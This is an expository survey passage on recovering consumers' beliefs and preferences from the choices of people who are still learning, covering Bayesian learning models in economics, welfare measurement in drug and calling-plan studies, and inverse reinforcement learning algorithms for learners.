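Suppose the consumer in the running example can read reviews of the new brand before buying, and λ is 0.5. Her low prior gives the new brand a weight of about 0.15. If the brand's true quality is 1.5, she buys it with probability 0.33. If its true quality were 2 and her prior were the same, the probability would be 0.57. The log-odds rise by 1 when quality rises by 0.5, so an analyst who knows the difference in quality can calculate λ as 0.5/1 = 0.5. Her prior cancels out of this comparison, so the analyst doesn't need to know it,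 and it doesn't have to be correct.

If λ were 1 or more, she would not think reading reviews was worth the effort. She would never buy the new brand, however good it was, and the analyst could learn nothing about its quality from her choices. The same problem arises with a consumer who gives up after one bad experience, because the analyst can learn only from people who still sometimes choose each option.

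Kristensen and Zhu first assume that people who look alike in the data are alike. Whatever those people believe, an analyst can then use their choices to recover the cost of information and the value of the features they are unsure about, up to a choice of units. The value of features they already know, such as price, is harder to recover, because these features also affect what people investigate. An analyst who knows people's prior, even if it is mistaken, can recover this value too. Otherwise the analyst has to assume much more about the prior's form, including a level and a slope for every option, and can then recover the prior from choices as well.

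That last result does not hold when people differ in hidden ways. The analyst can still recover the value of the uncertain features. Recovering the value of the known features takes further restrictions, plus either some knowledge of the prior or a guarantee that it is not too far from the truth. But the prior now appears in the equations together with the unknown distribution of the hidden differences. Kristensen and Zhu see little hope of separating the two without very strong assumptions, though they have not proved it impossible. Since shoppers surely differ in ways that no data set records, an analyst who wants to know their priors will probably have to ask them.

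A survey could also show what people knew, which the method takes as given. The analyst has to say in advance which features people were sure of, which they had to investigate and which made investigating easier or harder. A shopper may well know the price of ketchup but not its taste, while with health insurance she may be unsure of both price and quality. The theory also covers only a single choice, as Rawat and Rust point out about earlier work on rational inattention. To apply it to someone who buys repeatedly, the analyst would have to track how her beliefs change with each purchase.

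## Judging what consumers would choose if they were informed

An analyst who knows what a shopper believed can also ask what the shopper would have bought if she had known the products well. Courts face this question when a company has misdescribed a product, and regulators face it when they consider making sellers publish more information. They can't answer it with consumer surplus, the usual measure of consumers' benefits.

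### What the demand curve measures

Jules Dupuit introduced the idea behind that measure in 1844. If a traveller crosses a toll bridge once more each week when the toll falls from 10 cents to 9, the extra crossing must be worth between 9 and 10 cents to her. Adding up such values gives the area under the demand curve. *Foundations of Welfare Economics and Product Market Applications* (McFadden, 2017) traces this history and lists the assumptions that later work added, including that consumers are fully informed. If a traveller pays the toll because she wrongly thinks the bridge leads to the market, Dupuit's method would still count her crossing as a benefit.

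Suppose the consumer in the running example buys the new brand for the first time, and her packet happens to have a quality of 1.2. She expected a utility of 0.5, her prior mean, and experienced 1.2. Her full-information utility, the utility she would have expected had she known the brand's true quality, was 1.5. The familiar brand would have given her 1, so she expected the new brand to be worse, but it turned out to be better. Of the new brand's three utilities, only the expected one affects her demand.

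The error carries over to the benefit of having the new brand in the shop at all. In the logit model, the area under the demand curve for a brand with perceived quality m is log(1 + e^(m − 1)), measured in units of quality per shopping trip. To find the benefit consumers actually get, the analyst adds the probability of buying the brand multiplied by the gap between its true and its perceived quality:

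| Perceived quality | Probability of buying | Area under the demand curve | Average benefit experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the usual prior) | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| 1.5 (fully informed) | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 2.5 (after a lavish campaign) | 0.82 | 1.70 | 0.88 |

The benefit is positive even for pessimists because on some trips their mood favours the new brand. Ignorance lowers the pessimist's benefit by 0.12 per trip, from 0.97 to 0.85. If a campaign then makes her too optimistic, the area under the demand curve rises by 1.23, although she is only 0.03 better off. These figures leave out the value of what she learns for later trips.

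*Welfare calculations in discrete choice models when anticipated and experienced attributes differ* (Train, 2015) is a guide to such calculations, which can help a court assess damages for false advertising. The court still has to decide what the consumer would have believed without the advertisement. The campaign in the table left her 0.09 per trip worse off than if she had known the truth, but slightly better off than if she had remained as pessimistic as before.

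Judging welfare is in one respect easier than recovering beliefs. An analyst could not tell pessimistic Paula from cautious Cora by any record of their purchases, but the new brand is worth 1.5 to both of them once they know it well. With data on enough experienced buyers, the analyst can estimate that value without knowing which woman is pessimistic and which is cautious.

### Removing uncertainty from the model

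An analyst can use an estimated learning model to simulate informed consumers directly. The analyst keeps the estimated tastes, replaces each consumer's beliefs with the truth, sets her perception variance to zero, and calculates what she would choose.

Crawford and Shum (2005), in *Uncertainty and Learning in Pharmaceutical Demand*, did this for anti-ulcer drugs, using the prescriptions of 34,972 patients in Rome between 1990 and 1992. In their model, a doctor first diagnoses how ill the patient is, then prescribes one of four drugs or a fifth option that groups 19 minor ones. Each drug affects the patient's symptoms and, separately, her chance of recovery. Both effects vary between patients, and a patient and her doctor learn about them only by trying the drug.

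The estimates implied that patients learned quickly. For one type of patient, a single prescription of ranitidine, the market leader, reduced the perception variance for symptom relief from 2.48 to 0.70. Because patients were also risk-averse, this drop in uncertainty gave them a strong reason to stay with the first drug they tried.

Crawford and Shum then simulated 5,000 patients under different conditions. Utility is negative because illness is unpleasant:

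| Condition | Average discounted utility |
|---|---|
| Patients know how well each drug suits them | −26.4 |
| Patients learn by experience, as in the data | −28.7 |
| Patients must keep taking the first drug | −30.6 |
| Doctors can't diagnose the severity of the illness | −31.9 |

Patients who must keep their first drug are 4.2 units worse off than fully informed ones, and learning recovers 1.9 of that, or 45%. (The paper's text gives −30.1 for these patients instead of −30.6, which would lower the share to 38%.) Crawford and Shum's conclusion that learning "dramatically" reduces the losses from uncertainty therefore seems too strong. Diagnosis is worth 3.2 units, more than patients would gain from complete information on top of it.

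The simulation changed what patients took far more than how well they felt. Ranitidine's market share fell from 60% to 22%, while that of the 19 minor drugs rose from 19% to 42%. An observer who judged by market share how well drugs suit patients would have greatly overrated ranitidine. The direction of the change is more trustworthy than the exact shares, because patients in the data tried only 1.16 drugs on average, and estimates of how well the untried drugs would have suited them depend largely on the model's assumptions.

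### Telephone plans and grocery deliveries

Pricing plans are a good test of these ideas because the analyst can often calculate which plan would have been cheapest. Many customers pay a flat monthly fee even though they use the service so little that paying per use would be cheaper, and economists have often called this irrational.

In *Choosing the Wrong Calling Plan?*, Miravete (2000) questioned that view with data from a 1986 experiment in Kentucky. Households in Louisville could pay $18.70 a month for unlimited local calls, or $14.02 plus a charge for each call. The second plan waived the call charges if they totaled $5 or less, but households that went over the limit paid for all their calls. Households within the limit therefore saved $4.68 by choosing the metered plan, while those over it were better off with the flat fee.

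Households were poor at predicting their own use. The correlation between expected and actual calls was only 0.34. But the households with the largest errors tended to be heavy users who had chosen the flat fee, which was cheaper for them. Within three months, households were also switching plans to save about $5 a month. Miravete and Palacios-Huerta (2014) likewise found that mistakes in a telephone tariff experiment did not last. They add that they would have reached the opposite conclusion had they ignored hidden differences between households.

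Customers may have to learn about the service as well as about themselves. *A Model of Consumer Learning for Service Quality and Usage* (Iyengar, Ansari and Gupta, 2007) estimated that mobile phone customers did more than 90% of their learning about quality in their first five encounters with the company. Learning helped customers waste fewer of the minutes they had paid for. It also gained the company about $75 per customer, mainly because more customers stayed.

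Mistakes lasted longer at the online grocer studied in *Price Discrimination with Experience Goods* (Goettler and Clay, 2006), even though customers could change plans at any time without a penalty. Of those who began on the flat fee, 79% used the service too little to justify the fee, and many stayed on the wrong plan.

Customers' expectations can be right on average and still produce this pattern. Suppose everyone will order five times a month, but half expect to order three times and half expect seven. If the flat fee breaks even at six orders, only the second group will choose it, and all of them will be wrong. Goettler and Clay estimated that the average customer expected a surplus of $118.54 from the service but lost $45.45. Nearly half had also chosen the wrong plan given their own expectations. That mistake cost them $43 each based on what they expected, but almost nothing based on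 what they experienced, because their expectations were wrong.

The model needed a switching cost to explain why customers stayed. In the 2006 paper, this is a one-time cost of $176, equivalent to $4.75 a week. *Tariff Choice with Consumer Learning and Switching Costs* (Goettler and Clay, 2011) also explains the preference for flat fees without assuming errors of judgement. The $208 a month cited earlier, as reported by Ching and colleagues, comes from this study. A cost that high probably stands in for something the model leaves out.

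Grubb and Osborne (2011), in *Cellular Service Demand*, allowed for biased beliefs. They compared the usage implied by mobile customers' plan choices with the usage on their bills. On average, customers underestimated how much they would want to call, how uncertain that prediction was, and how much their calling would vary from month to month. The later estimates also show that customers paid little attention to how many minutes they had already used. Grubb (2015) reports that overconfidence cost them $76 a year at 2002 to 2004 prices.

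It might seem to follow that companies should warn customers who are about to exceed their allowance. Yet the published version, *Cellular Service Demand* (2015), estimates that such alerts would have lowered average consumer welfare by $33 a year, once companies had adjusted their prices. A simulation that informs consumers but leaves prices unchanged, as in the drug study, can therefore exaggerate what they would gain. (In Rome, a regulator set the prices, so this was less of a concern.)

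The choice of model also affects what the analyst concludes a customer wants. Suppose she pays $50 a month for a flat plan, although another plan would cost $30 for the calls she makes, and she has stayed for a year:

| Explanation | What she wants | Effect of a reminder to compare plans | Effect of moving her to the cheaper plan automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| She likes not having to count minutes | Unlimited calls, even for $20 more | None | She is worse off |
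| She misjudges her future use | The lowest bill | None, unless it corrects her forecast | She saves $20 a month |
| Switching is a nuisance | The lowest bill, but not at the price of the effort | None | She saves $20 a month |
| She has not thought about her plan | The lowest bill | She switches | She saves $20 a month |

A regulator who had only the customer's bills could not choose between these policies. Sending reminders to a random half of customers would help, because those who switched would show that neither the effort of switching nor a preference for flat fees had kept them on their old plans.

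### Does informed choice show what a person values?

Economists who simulate informed consumers usually treat the result as better for those consumers than what they actually chose. The argument has four premises:

1. A consumer's tastes stay the same while she learns, so only her beliefs change.
2. Once she is informed, she chooses what she values most.
3. The analyst can work out what she would choose if she were informed.
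4. What she would value if informed is what counts as good for her.

If all four premises are true, the option she would choose when informed is the best one for her. The second premise fails for customers who know their plan is a bad one but never get round to changing it, and for shoppers who buy out of habit. The third is doubtful for products that few people have tried for long. Both are more plausible for the surveyed employees who misunderstood their health plans, because they were mistaken about costs and the researchers could calculate what each plan would have cost them. The first and fourth premises raise harder problems, because better data on purchases would not settle them.

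### Discovering a taste or acquiring one

Someone who dislikes her first olive and loves her fiftieth may have discovered that she likes olives, or eating them may have changed her taste. If she made a discovery, she may have been learning about olives or about her own taste. These two kinds of learning can be formally equivalent, and in both she is finding a value that was fixed before she ate any olives, whereas an acquired taste is formed by eating them.

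Learning about a product and acquiring a taste for it can produce the same purchases. Suppose, as in the running example, that Dina always enjoys the new brand at 1.5 but at first expects 0.5. Ada does not plan ahead, and her actual enjoyment grows with use, from 0.5 the first time to 1.0 the second and 1.3 the fifth. Both women buy the brand with probability 0.38 at first, 0.50 after one use and 0.57 after four.

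If an adviser persuades Dina and Ada to change brands, Dina benefits from the first purchase. Ada loses 0.5 on her first use compared with the familiar brand, and enjoys her second use only as much as she would have enjoyed the familiar brand. She needs five purchases before her total enjoyment is higher than it would have been. If the maker discontinued the brand after two, Dina would have gained 1.0 and Ada would have lost 0.5. An analyst who assumed that Ada had always valued the brand as much as she did in her later choices would wrongly recommend it to her.

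Other data can help tell them apart. If they were asked after their first use how much they enjoyed the brand, Dina would answer about 1.5 on average and Ada 0.5. A trustworthy report on the brand would also make Dina buy it more often before she had tried it. It would not do the same for Ada, because she already knows how much she would enjoy it now.

Researchers have used similar reasoning to separate advertisements that inform people from those that change their tastes. Ching and colleagues trace one test to a 1981 study by Leffler. Information matters less to people who already know a product, so if advertising still affects them, it must be changing their tastes. Daniel Ackerberg's 2003 study of yogurt found that advertising had a strong informative effect and no significant effect on tastes. Ching and Ishihara proposed another test, for drugs that contain the same chemical but have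 different brand names. Information about the chemical should help all the brands equally, while persuasion should help only the advertised brand. Neither test is conclusive. For example, Leffler's test would wrongly classify an advertisement as informative if it changed only newcomers' tastes.

When tastes do change, the analyst can still add up a person's enjoyment over time, as in Ada's case, if that enjoyment stays on a single scale. This helps less when the change affects what the person thinks is worth enjoying, as when someone becomes religious or has a child. They may be well informed both before and after the change and still disagree with their earlier self, and their choices do not show which view should count. This is hardly a concern for ulcer drugs, because people value relief from stomach pain from the start.

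### Who decides what is a mistake?

The fourth premise gives the analyst some authority over the consumer, since the analyst decides which of her choices were informed. A Louisville household that paid $18.70 when it could have paid $14.02 made a mistake if all it wanted was a low bill, but not if it wanted to talk without keeping track of the time. An analyst who calls the choice a mistake is making an assumption about what people ought to care about.

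Medical trials raise the same problem. Ching and colleagues describe a study by Chan and Hamilton of patients in a trial of HIV treatments, who learned about the treatments' effects during the trial and could leave at any time. Their decisions to stay or leave reflected side effects as well as benefits to the immune system, so a treatment that did less for the immune system could still be preferable overall. Doctors who assumed that patients left because they didn't understand the benefits would have misjudged what those patients valued.

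In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to keep the analyst's own values out of such judgements as far as possible. Roughly, they count one option as better than another for a person only if she never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the circumstances. This rule is too cautious for someone who is learning. If we ignore random moods, the consumer in the running example picks the familiar brand before she knows the new one and the new brand afterwards, so the rule ranks neither above the other. Bernheim and Rangel therefore let the analyst set aside choices for which there is independent evidence of a malfunction, such as a failure to notice or understand the options. The analyst still has to judge what counts as a malfunction.

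Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin accept that choices alone cannot separate mistakes from preferences, but they argued in 2007 that choices combined with modest assumptions sometimes can. If we assume that a shopper prefers more money to less, her choice between bets reveals what she believes, as in the earlier example about rain. Suppose she can bet, for the same prize, either on a coin toss or that most regular users of both brands prefer the new one, and she chooses the coin toss. If most of them do prefer the new brand, she was mistaken about a fact, and we can say so without judging her taste. Her own taste may still differ from theirs, so her mistake doesn't prove that she should buy the new brand.

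An analyst can also leave more of the judgement to the consumer by giving her the information and seeing whether she changes her choice. The Louisville households that switched plans after seeing their bills were correcting mistakes by their own standards. Those that kept the flat fee after seeing the same bills may have had reasons to, so an analyst needs evidence besides the $4.68 to call them mistaken.

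## Algorithms that infer rewards from someone still learning

The Louisville households could correct their mistakes because the telephone company sent them bills. A recommendation system or a household robot often has to act before the person it serves has learned what she wants, and it may have little data besides her choices. Computer scientists have designed several algorithms for this situation, building on inverse reinforcement learning, whose standard model is close to the one economists use for dynamic choices.

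### The formula both fields use

Rawat and Rust set out the correspondence. Suppose a person in state s takes action a, receives the reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state s′. With β as the discount factor, both fields give the probability of that action as

P(a | s) = e^(Q(s, a)) / Σ e^(Q(s, a′)),

where the sum covers every available action a′, and

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × E[V(s′) | s, a]

V(s) = log Σ e^(Q(s, a′)).

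Q is the value of taking an action and then choosing sensibly afterwards, and V is the value of reaching a state. If the future doesn't matter, Q equals the reward, and the formula becomes the logit model for a single purchase.

Economists derive the formula by assuming that passing moods, which the analyst can't see, affect people's choices. Computer scientists usually derive it from maximum causal entropy, a method that Brian Ziebart and colleagues published in 2010. The observer describes behaviour by its features, such as the length and steepness of a driver's routes. The method then finds the most random behaviour with the same average feature totals as the expert's. That behaviour follows the formula above, with a reward that is a weighted sum of the features. Rawat and Rust see no clear reason why people should care how random their behaviour is, but both interpretations imply the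 same probabilities.

To find the weights, the observer starts with a guess, calculates what someone with those weights would do, and compares the resulting feature totals with the real ones. If real drivers climb fewer hills than the model predicts, the weight on hills goes down. The observer repeats this until the totals match. The final weights are also the maximum likelihood estimate, because the gap between the totals is the slope of the log-likelihood. An early version correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes in a test sample of taxi trips in Pittsburgh.

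Many rewards fit the same behaviour, and economists and computer scientists choose among them differently. Economists typically fix the reward of one anchor action. Computer scientists have used more abstract principles, such as Ng and Russell's original preference for rewards under which the expert beats every alternative by a wide margin. An anchor is at least a checkable claim about the person. The choice of reward may not matter if the goal is only to train a machine to copy an expert, but it does when conditions change. In a simulation that Rawat and Rust describe, a four-legged robot that had learned by imitation failed completely when researchers disabled two of its legs. Using a reward recovered by another method, it developed a new way of crawling.

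Economics and inverse reinforcement learning both usually assume that people know how their actions affect what happens next. Economists state this assumption openly and call it rational expectations. Rawat and Rust point out that many recent inverse reinforcement learning algorithms, which work directly from recorded changes of state, rely on it implicitly. If people are still learning what their options are worth, the state also has to include their current beliefs. Economists' learning models include these beliefs, but standard inverse reinforcement learning does not.

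### Why the standard method fails on a learner

For first-time buyers in the running example, the standard method makes the same mistake as the analyst who assumed full information. It treats both their pessimism and their curiosity as part of the reward. If buying the new brand is the only feature, its estimated weight is −0.5, or −0.2 if the consumers also have a gain from trial of 0.3.

Most versions allow for error by assuming that people are Boltzmann-rational, computer scientists' term for choosing by the logit formula. A "rationality parameter" sets how closely choices follow values. But these errors are independent across choices, so they average out. If an informed consumer prefers the new brand and buys it 62% of the time, there is a 99% chance that after 100 trips she has bought it more often than the other brand.

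A learner's errors can persist. Suppose consumers whose tastes have no random component each get one free sample of a new brand, then always buy whichever brand seems better. Half of them give up on the new brand immediately and never return, and others leave later, so watching them for longer would not reveal which brand is better.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies what this means for a robot that tries to help. In the model, a person asks for one of several options, the robot decides which one she gets, and she experiences the result. The robot sees her requests but not how much she enjoys what she gets.

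If she already knows what she wants and her only mistakes are random, the robot can provide whatever she has asked for most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the expected total loss then stays below a fixed limit, however long this goes on. For a consumer who asks for the new brand 62% of the time, the limit is about 16 units of quality, or 33 wrong purchases.

The same robot can fail permanently when the person is still learning. Chan and colleagues prove this for a choice between an option of known value and an unfamiliar one, as in the running example. A consumer disappointed by a sample of the unfamiliar brand asks for the familiar one. The robot provides it, so the consumer learns nothing more about the unfamiliar brand and keeps asking for the familiar one.

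A better robot sometimes overrules her. It might order the new brand on trips 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and otherwise order whatever she has asked for most. A typical consumer with a disappointing sample perceives the new brand's quality as 0.6. Two average trials raise this to 1.05, and she starts asking for it. The forced trials soon become so rare that she loses very little from them. Chan and colleagues prove that a robot of this kind will eventually find the best option for anyone who most often requests whichever option has the best average results so far.

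They also found that a poor learner can be easier to help than a good one. Suppose a product either works or fails, and a person repeats her request after a success and changes it after a failure. On her own, she would never settle on the best product. But each new request shows the robot whether the last product worked, so the robot can explore as efficiently as if it had seen the results itself.

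In one of their simulations, the best way for the robot to assist a learner was to try options on her behalf first, then let her choose while it watched, and finally provide the option that seemed best. A robot trained with a noisy expert never explored for her.

### Inferring rewards from changes in behaviour

An observer who only wants to know the reward can't order free trials, but can watch how the learner's behaviour changes. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, assume that the learner's policy (her rule for choosing actions) keeps improving. At each step she works out how valuable each action would be if she followed her current policy afterwards. Her new policy then applies the logit formula to those values. An observer can therefore infer the values from her new policy, and look for a reward that would have produced them under the old one.

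The learners in the tests were programs that used various reinforcement learning algorithms. The observer trained on the recovered reward and could outperform the learner it had watched, because the learner had not finished learning and the observer could keep practising.

But people don't always improve. In the running example, a consumer whose first experience with the new brand is unlucky buys it less often afterwards. An observer who assumes that every change is an improvement would conclude that the familiar brand is better for her.

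Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020) make a similar objection in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*. Their algorithm, LOGEL, instead assumes that the learner adjusts her policy in the direction that would raise her expected reward fastest (the gradient). Such a learner can still get worse for a while, for example by taking too large a step.

Suppose a consumer's policy has a single parameter, the log-odds of buying the new brand, which starts at −0.5. The gradient is P(1 − P) times the new brand's advantage, where P is her probability of buying it. P starts at 0.38, so if the true advantage is 0.5, the gradient is 0.12. With a learning rate of 1, her log-odds rise by 0.12 and P rises to 0.41. An observer who knows the learning rate can divide the change in log-odds by P(1 − P) to recover the advantage of 0.5, whereas the standard method would infer −0.5.

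The observer usually doesn't know the policy or the learning rate, so LOGEL estimates them:

1. For each stage of learning, find the policy parameters that make the observed actions most probable.
2. Estimate how a small change in each parameter would affect the feature totals.
3. Guess the learning rates, and find the reward weights that best explain how the parameters changed between stages.
4. Keep those weights, re-estimate the learning rates, and repeat the last two steps until the answers stop changing.

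An observer who doesn't know the learning rates can recover only the relative sizes of the weights, because a fast learner with weak preferences can change as much as a slow learner with strong ones.

Ramponi and colleagues first tested LOGEL on a small grid with five kinds of area, each with its own reward. When the observer knew the learner's policy and had enough data to estimate the gradient well, one learning step was enough to recover the reward. The observer needed more steps when the estimates were noisier. They then compared LOGEL with the method of Jacq and colleagues, using four kinds of learner and estimated policies. LOGEL recovered the reward for all four, including those that did not follow a gradient. Jacq and colleagues' method failed on the gradient-based learner and needed more steps than LOGEL for two of the others.

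LOGEL found useful rewards in both of two simulated robot tasks, although training with one of those rewards was slower. The older method failed on one task. This comparison is less clear because LOGEL used reward features that the researchers had chosen, while the older method had to learn its reward with a neural network. The researchers also left out the first ten learning steps because they were too noisy, but those might be most of the steps a consumer takes in learning about a new product.

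*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the hand-chosen features with a neural network. The observer sees every state and action, and knows that the learner follows the gradient. The learning rate is small, and the observer knows it too. The method groups consecutive episodes into bundles, estimates one policy for each bundle, and trains the network to find rewards that explain how the policy changes between bundles. A larger bundle contains more data, but the learner's policy changes more within it.

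In a seven-by-seven grid, the goal was worth 20 and the other squares carried penalties. The learner practised for 5,000 episodes, which the observer divided into bundles of 15. A new policy trained on the recovered reward scored 57.8 on average, about the same as the learner's own 57.5. The first 750 episodes were enough to reveal the rough shape of the reward. Results were worse when the observer's model of the policy differed too much from the real one. When the model had twice as many hidden units as the learner's network, the average score fell to 46.9. The estimates were least certain for squares the learner seldom visited.

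Sivakumar and colleagues tested the method only on a learner that followed the assumed rule. A Bayesian consumer's learning rate isn't constant. In the running example, an average first use raises her log-odds by 0.5 and an average second use by only 0.17. An observer who assumed a constant learning rate of 1 would infer an advantage of 2.1 from the first change and 0.7 from the second. Bundling would also suit shopping poorly, because a single use can change a consumer's beliefs a lot.

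### When a learner reveals more than an expert

In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) found that watching a learner can be more informative than watching an expert.

In the simplest example, a person chooses between two actions. One leads to an apple and the other to a banana, but sometimes the outcomes are swapped. If swaps happen half the time, an expert knows that her action makes no difference, so she chooses at random regardless of which fruit she likes. A learner doesn't know this yet, so if she gets an apple and repeats the action, she probably likes apples, and if she switches to the other action, she probably doesn't.

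Suppose a fruit she likes is worth 1 to her and one she dislikes is worth −1. She now values the action she tried at 1 or −1, and still values the other at her starting estimate of 0. With a rationality parameter of 1, she repeats the action with probability 0.73 if she likes apples and 0.27 if she doesn't. After seeing her repeat it once, an observer who began with no idea of her taste would be 73% sure that she likes apples.

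The algorithm applies this reasoning to longer records by running a simulated learner for each possible reward:

1. Give every simulated learner the same starting estimates.
2. Calculate how probable the person's next episode would be for each simulated learner, and raise or lower the probability of that reward accordingly.
3. Fill in what the person would have received in that episode under each possible reward, and update each simulated learner's estimates.
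4. Go on to the next episode.

Giles and Chan designed a second environment, with four states and three actions, in which an expert behaves identically under four different rewards. The observer could not tell which reward was right by watching the expert, but became almost certain of it after watching a learner with a rationality parameter of 5 for 500 episodes.

An observer can tell such rewards apart by watching a learner, because she compares options she has tried with options she hasn't. Suppose two products are worth 2 and 2.5 to one person, and −2 and −1.5 to another. Once they know the products, both people choose the better one 62% of the time, because its value is higher by 0.5 for each of them. But if both start with an estimate of 0 for each product and try the worse one first, the first person is pleasantly surprised and repeats her choice with probability 0.88, while the second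 is disappointed and repeats hers with probability 0.12.

The observer has to know the starting estimates to draw this conclusion. Someone who values the products at 2 and 2.5 and starts with estimates of 0 behaves just like someone who values them at 0 and 0.5 and starts with estimates of −2. Giles and Chan avoided this problem by giving the observer the learner's true starting estimates. Economists have the same problem with the prior mean.

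Experts were sometimes more informative than learners, as in the fruit example when swaps were rare. Giles and Chan also tested a five-by-five grid where the person sometimes slips sideways, with 25 possible rewards. The learner revealed more when the rationality parameter was 2, and the expert revealed more when it was 10. Across randomly generated environments with three to six states, each of the learner's episodes revealed less on average than each of the expert's. The learner's whole sequence still revealed more, because its episodes gave evidence about many different questions while the expert's kept giving evidence about the same one.

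They then gave the observer the wrong model. In the grid, when the observer treated a learner as an expert, it gave the true reward a probability of barely above 4% after 181 episodes, about the same as a random guess among 25 rewards. Treating an expert as a learner was about as bad. When the person was learning, modelling them as a learner usually helped even if the details were wrong. These tests varied a parameter between 0 and 1 that sets how much the learner relies on the rewards that actually follow an action, rather than on existing estimates of what will follow. When its true value was 0.5, the observer gave the true reward a probability of at least 20% for any assumed value up to 0.8. When the assumed value was furthest from the truth, the result was about as poor as ignoring learning.

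This is encouraging evidence that an approximate model of learning is good enough, but it is limited because the wrong models belonged to the same family as the right one and the observer always knew the rationality parameter. Giles and Chan also point out that their results support the common practice of letting people rehearse a task before recording them. This makes sense if the observer will treat them as experts, but an observer who can model learning may lose useful evidence by not recording the rehearsal.

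### Recovering beliefs instead of rewards

A more recent method is designed to recover the learner's current beliefs instead of the true reward. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) study learners who choose partly at random, for example by Thompson sampling. On each shopping trip, a consumer using Thompson sampling draws one plausible quality for each brand from her beliefs and buys the brand with the highest draw. She explores more often when she is more uncertain.

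In the running example, she buys the new brand with probability 0.31 before trying it. The observer knows her prior variance and the experience variance, and can count her purchases to calculate her perception variance. The observer then asks what perceived quality would produce her purchase probability. With average experiences, the results are:

| Past uses | Probability of buying | Perceived advantage recovered | Advantage inferred from the logit formula |
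|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.4 | 2.2 |

The recovered figures are her beliefs, which approach the true advantage of 0.5 as she learns. The logit formula eventually overestimates the advantage because it counts her growing certainty as a stronger preference.

With several unfamiliar brands, Thompson sampling has no simple formula that an observer can reverse, so Petriconi and colleagues use a family of similar rules that have one. In these rules, the probability of choosing an option depends on how far its perceived quality is above a common threshold, divided by the standard deviation of the learner's belief. The observer estimates the probabilities, calculates the standard deviations from past choices, and solves for the differences in perceived quality, where the threshold cancels out.

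The calculation becomes unreliable once the learner nearly always picks the same option. If a shopper chooses the new brand on all 50 observed trips and the observer estimates the probability of that choice as 1, the calculated perceived advantage is infinite. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only the periods when the learner is still exploring.

In simulations with four options, the method had a small, bounded error even when the learner's rule differed from the one the observer assumed. But estimating the probabilities from choices took a lot of data. In the main test of this step, the learner made between 500 and 2,000 choices before each update of its beliefs. No shopper behaves like this, and pooling the choices of 500 shoppers wouldn't be equivalent, because their luck would have differed and led them to different beliefs.

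Petriconi and colleagues contrast their method with a 2022 method by Wenshuo Guo and colleagues, which recovers the options' true average rewards but requires the observer to know exactly how the learner makes decisions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume very little about the learner. In one version, she only has to be "no-regret", meaning that her average loss compared with the best fixed policy shrinks to zero over time. This weak assumption limits how much of the reward an observer can recover.

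### How the economists' models compare

Economists' learning models differ from these algorithms mainly in how they treat beliefs the observer can't see:

| Method | What the observer sees | What the observer assumes about learning | Treatment of beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdem and Keane's learning model | Purchases, prices and advertisements | Bayes' rule, with most of its parameters estimated | Averages over the beliefs a consumer might hold |
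| Jacq and colleagues | Behaviour at successive stages | Each policy improves on the last | Not modelled separately |
| Ramponi and colleagues | Behaviour at successive stages | Gradient steps, with learning rates estimated | Not modelled separately |
| Sivakumar and colleagues | All states and actions | Gradient steps with a known learning rate | Not modelled separately |
| Giles and Chan | All states and actions | A specified rule and starting estimates | Calculates one set of beliefs for each possible reward |
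| Petriconi and colleagues | Choices | A rule close to a known one, with known variances | Recovers them from choice probabilities |

Giles and Chan's algorithm is the closest to the economists' approach. Both simulate a learner going through the real person's history and compute how probable each choice would have been. But Giles and Chan's observer sees everything that determines the reward. If the person gets an apple, the observer knows exactly how much reward she received under each possible taste. Purchase records don't contain this information, so each possible reward is consistent with many different beliefs.

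Researchers could adapt the algorithm by simulating many possible experiences for each reward and averaging the results, which would make it much like the simulated maximum likelihood that economists already use. This would take a lot of computation for a robot with thousands of possible states, but it seems worth trying for film recommendations, where the observer knows what someone watched but not how much she enjoyed it.

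The observer may also be unsure which learning rule a person follows. Giles and Chan suggest treating the rule as another unknown and giving each candidate rule a probability. Economists estimate some of the rule's parameters, such as how noisy experiences are, but most assume that people follow Bayes' rule. An exception was the study of asthma prescriptions, whose model allowed doctors to give extra weight to evidence from some patients.

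Economists study real people but don't know what those people truly want, so they can check only whether a model predicts people's choices. The algorithms in this section had to recover rewards that the researchers already knew, but the learners were computer programs. An experiment with paid volunteers could combine human learners with known rewards. The airline experiment would be a good starting point, because its researchers set both the payment for an on-time flight and each airline's punctuality. An algorithm could try to work out which airline was best on each route from the participants' choices alone, and the researchers could check its answer.

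## How much of a learner's reward can be recovered

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove what an observer can recover from any learner who meets a stated assumption, and they prove limits on what any observer can recover. Tests on simulated learners, by contrast, show only how well an algorithm does on the learners its designers tried.

### Two kinds of learner

In the simplest version of the model, a learner chooses among the same options for T rounds and finds out after each choice how rewarding it was. The observer sees her choices but not her rewards, and has to estimate the reward of every option in each round. In a more general version, her choices also move her between states, as in the robot tasks.

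They consider two assumptions about the learner:

- **She is no-regret.** Her total loss, compared with always choosing the best option, is at most f(T), and f(T)/T shrinks to zero as T grows. She can learn in any way that achieves this.
- **She is Boltzmann-rational and her estimates converge.** She chooses by the logit formula, using her current estimate of each option's reward multiplied by her rationality parameter, β. Her estimates approach the truth quickly enough that her average error shrinks to zero.

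They also measure the observer's error in three ways. The least demanding is how much someone would lose by choosing the option the observer thinks is best. The next uses the KL divergence to compare the choice probabilities implied by the estimated and true rewards. The last is the largest error in the estimated reward of any option.

| Measure of the observer's error | No-regret learner | Boltzmann-rational learner |
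|---|---|---|
| Loss from choosing the apparent best option | Average error shrinks to zero | Conjecture |
| Difference in choice probabilities | No method can guarantee this | Conjecture |
| Largest error in any reward | No method can guarantee this | Average error shrinks to zero |

The table is the same for one state or several, except that the last measure gives less weight to states the learner rarely visits.

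### Finding the best option and nothing else

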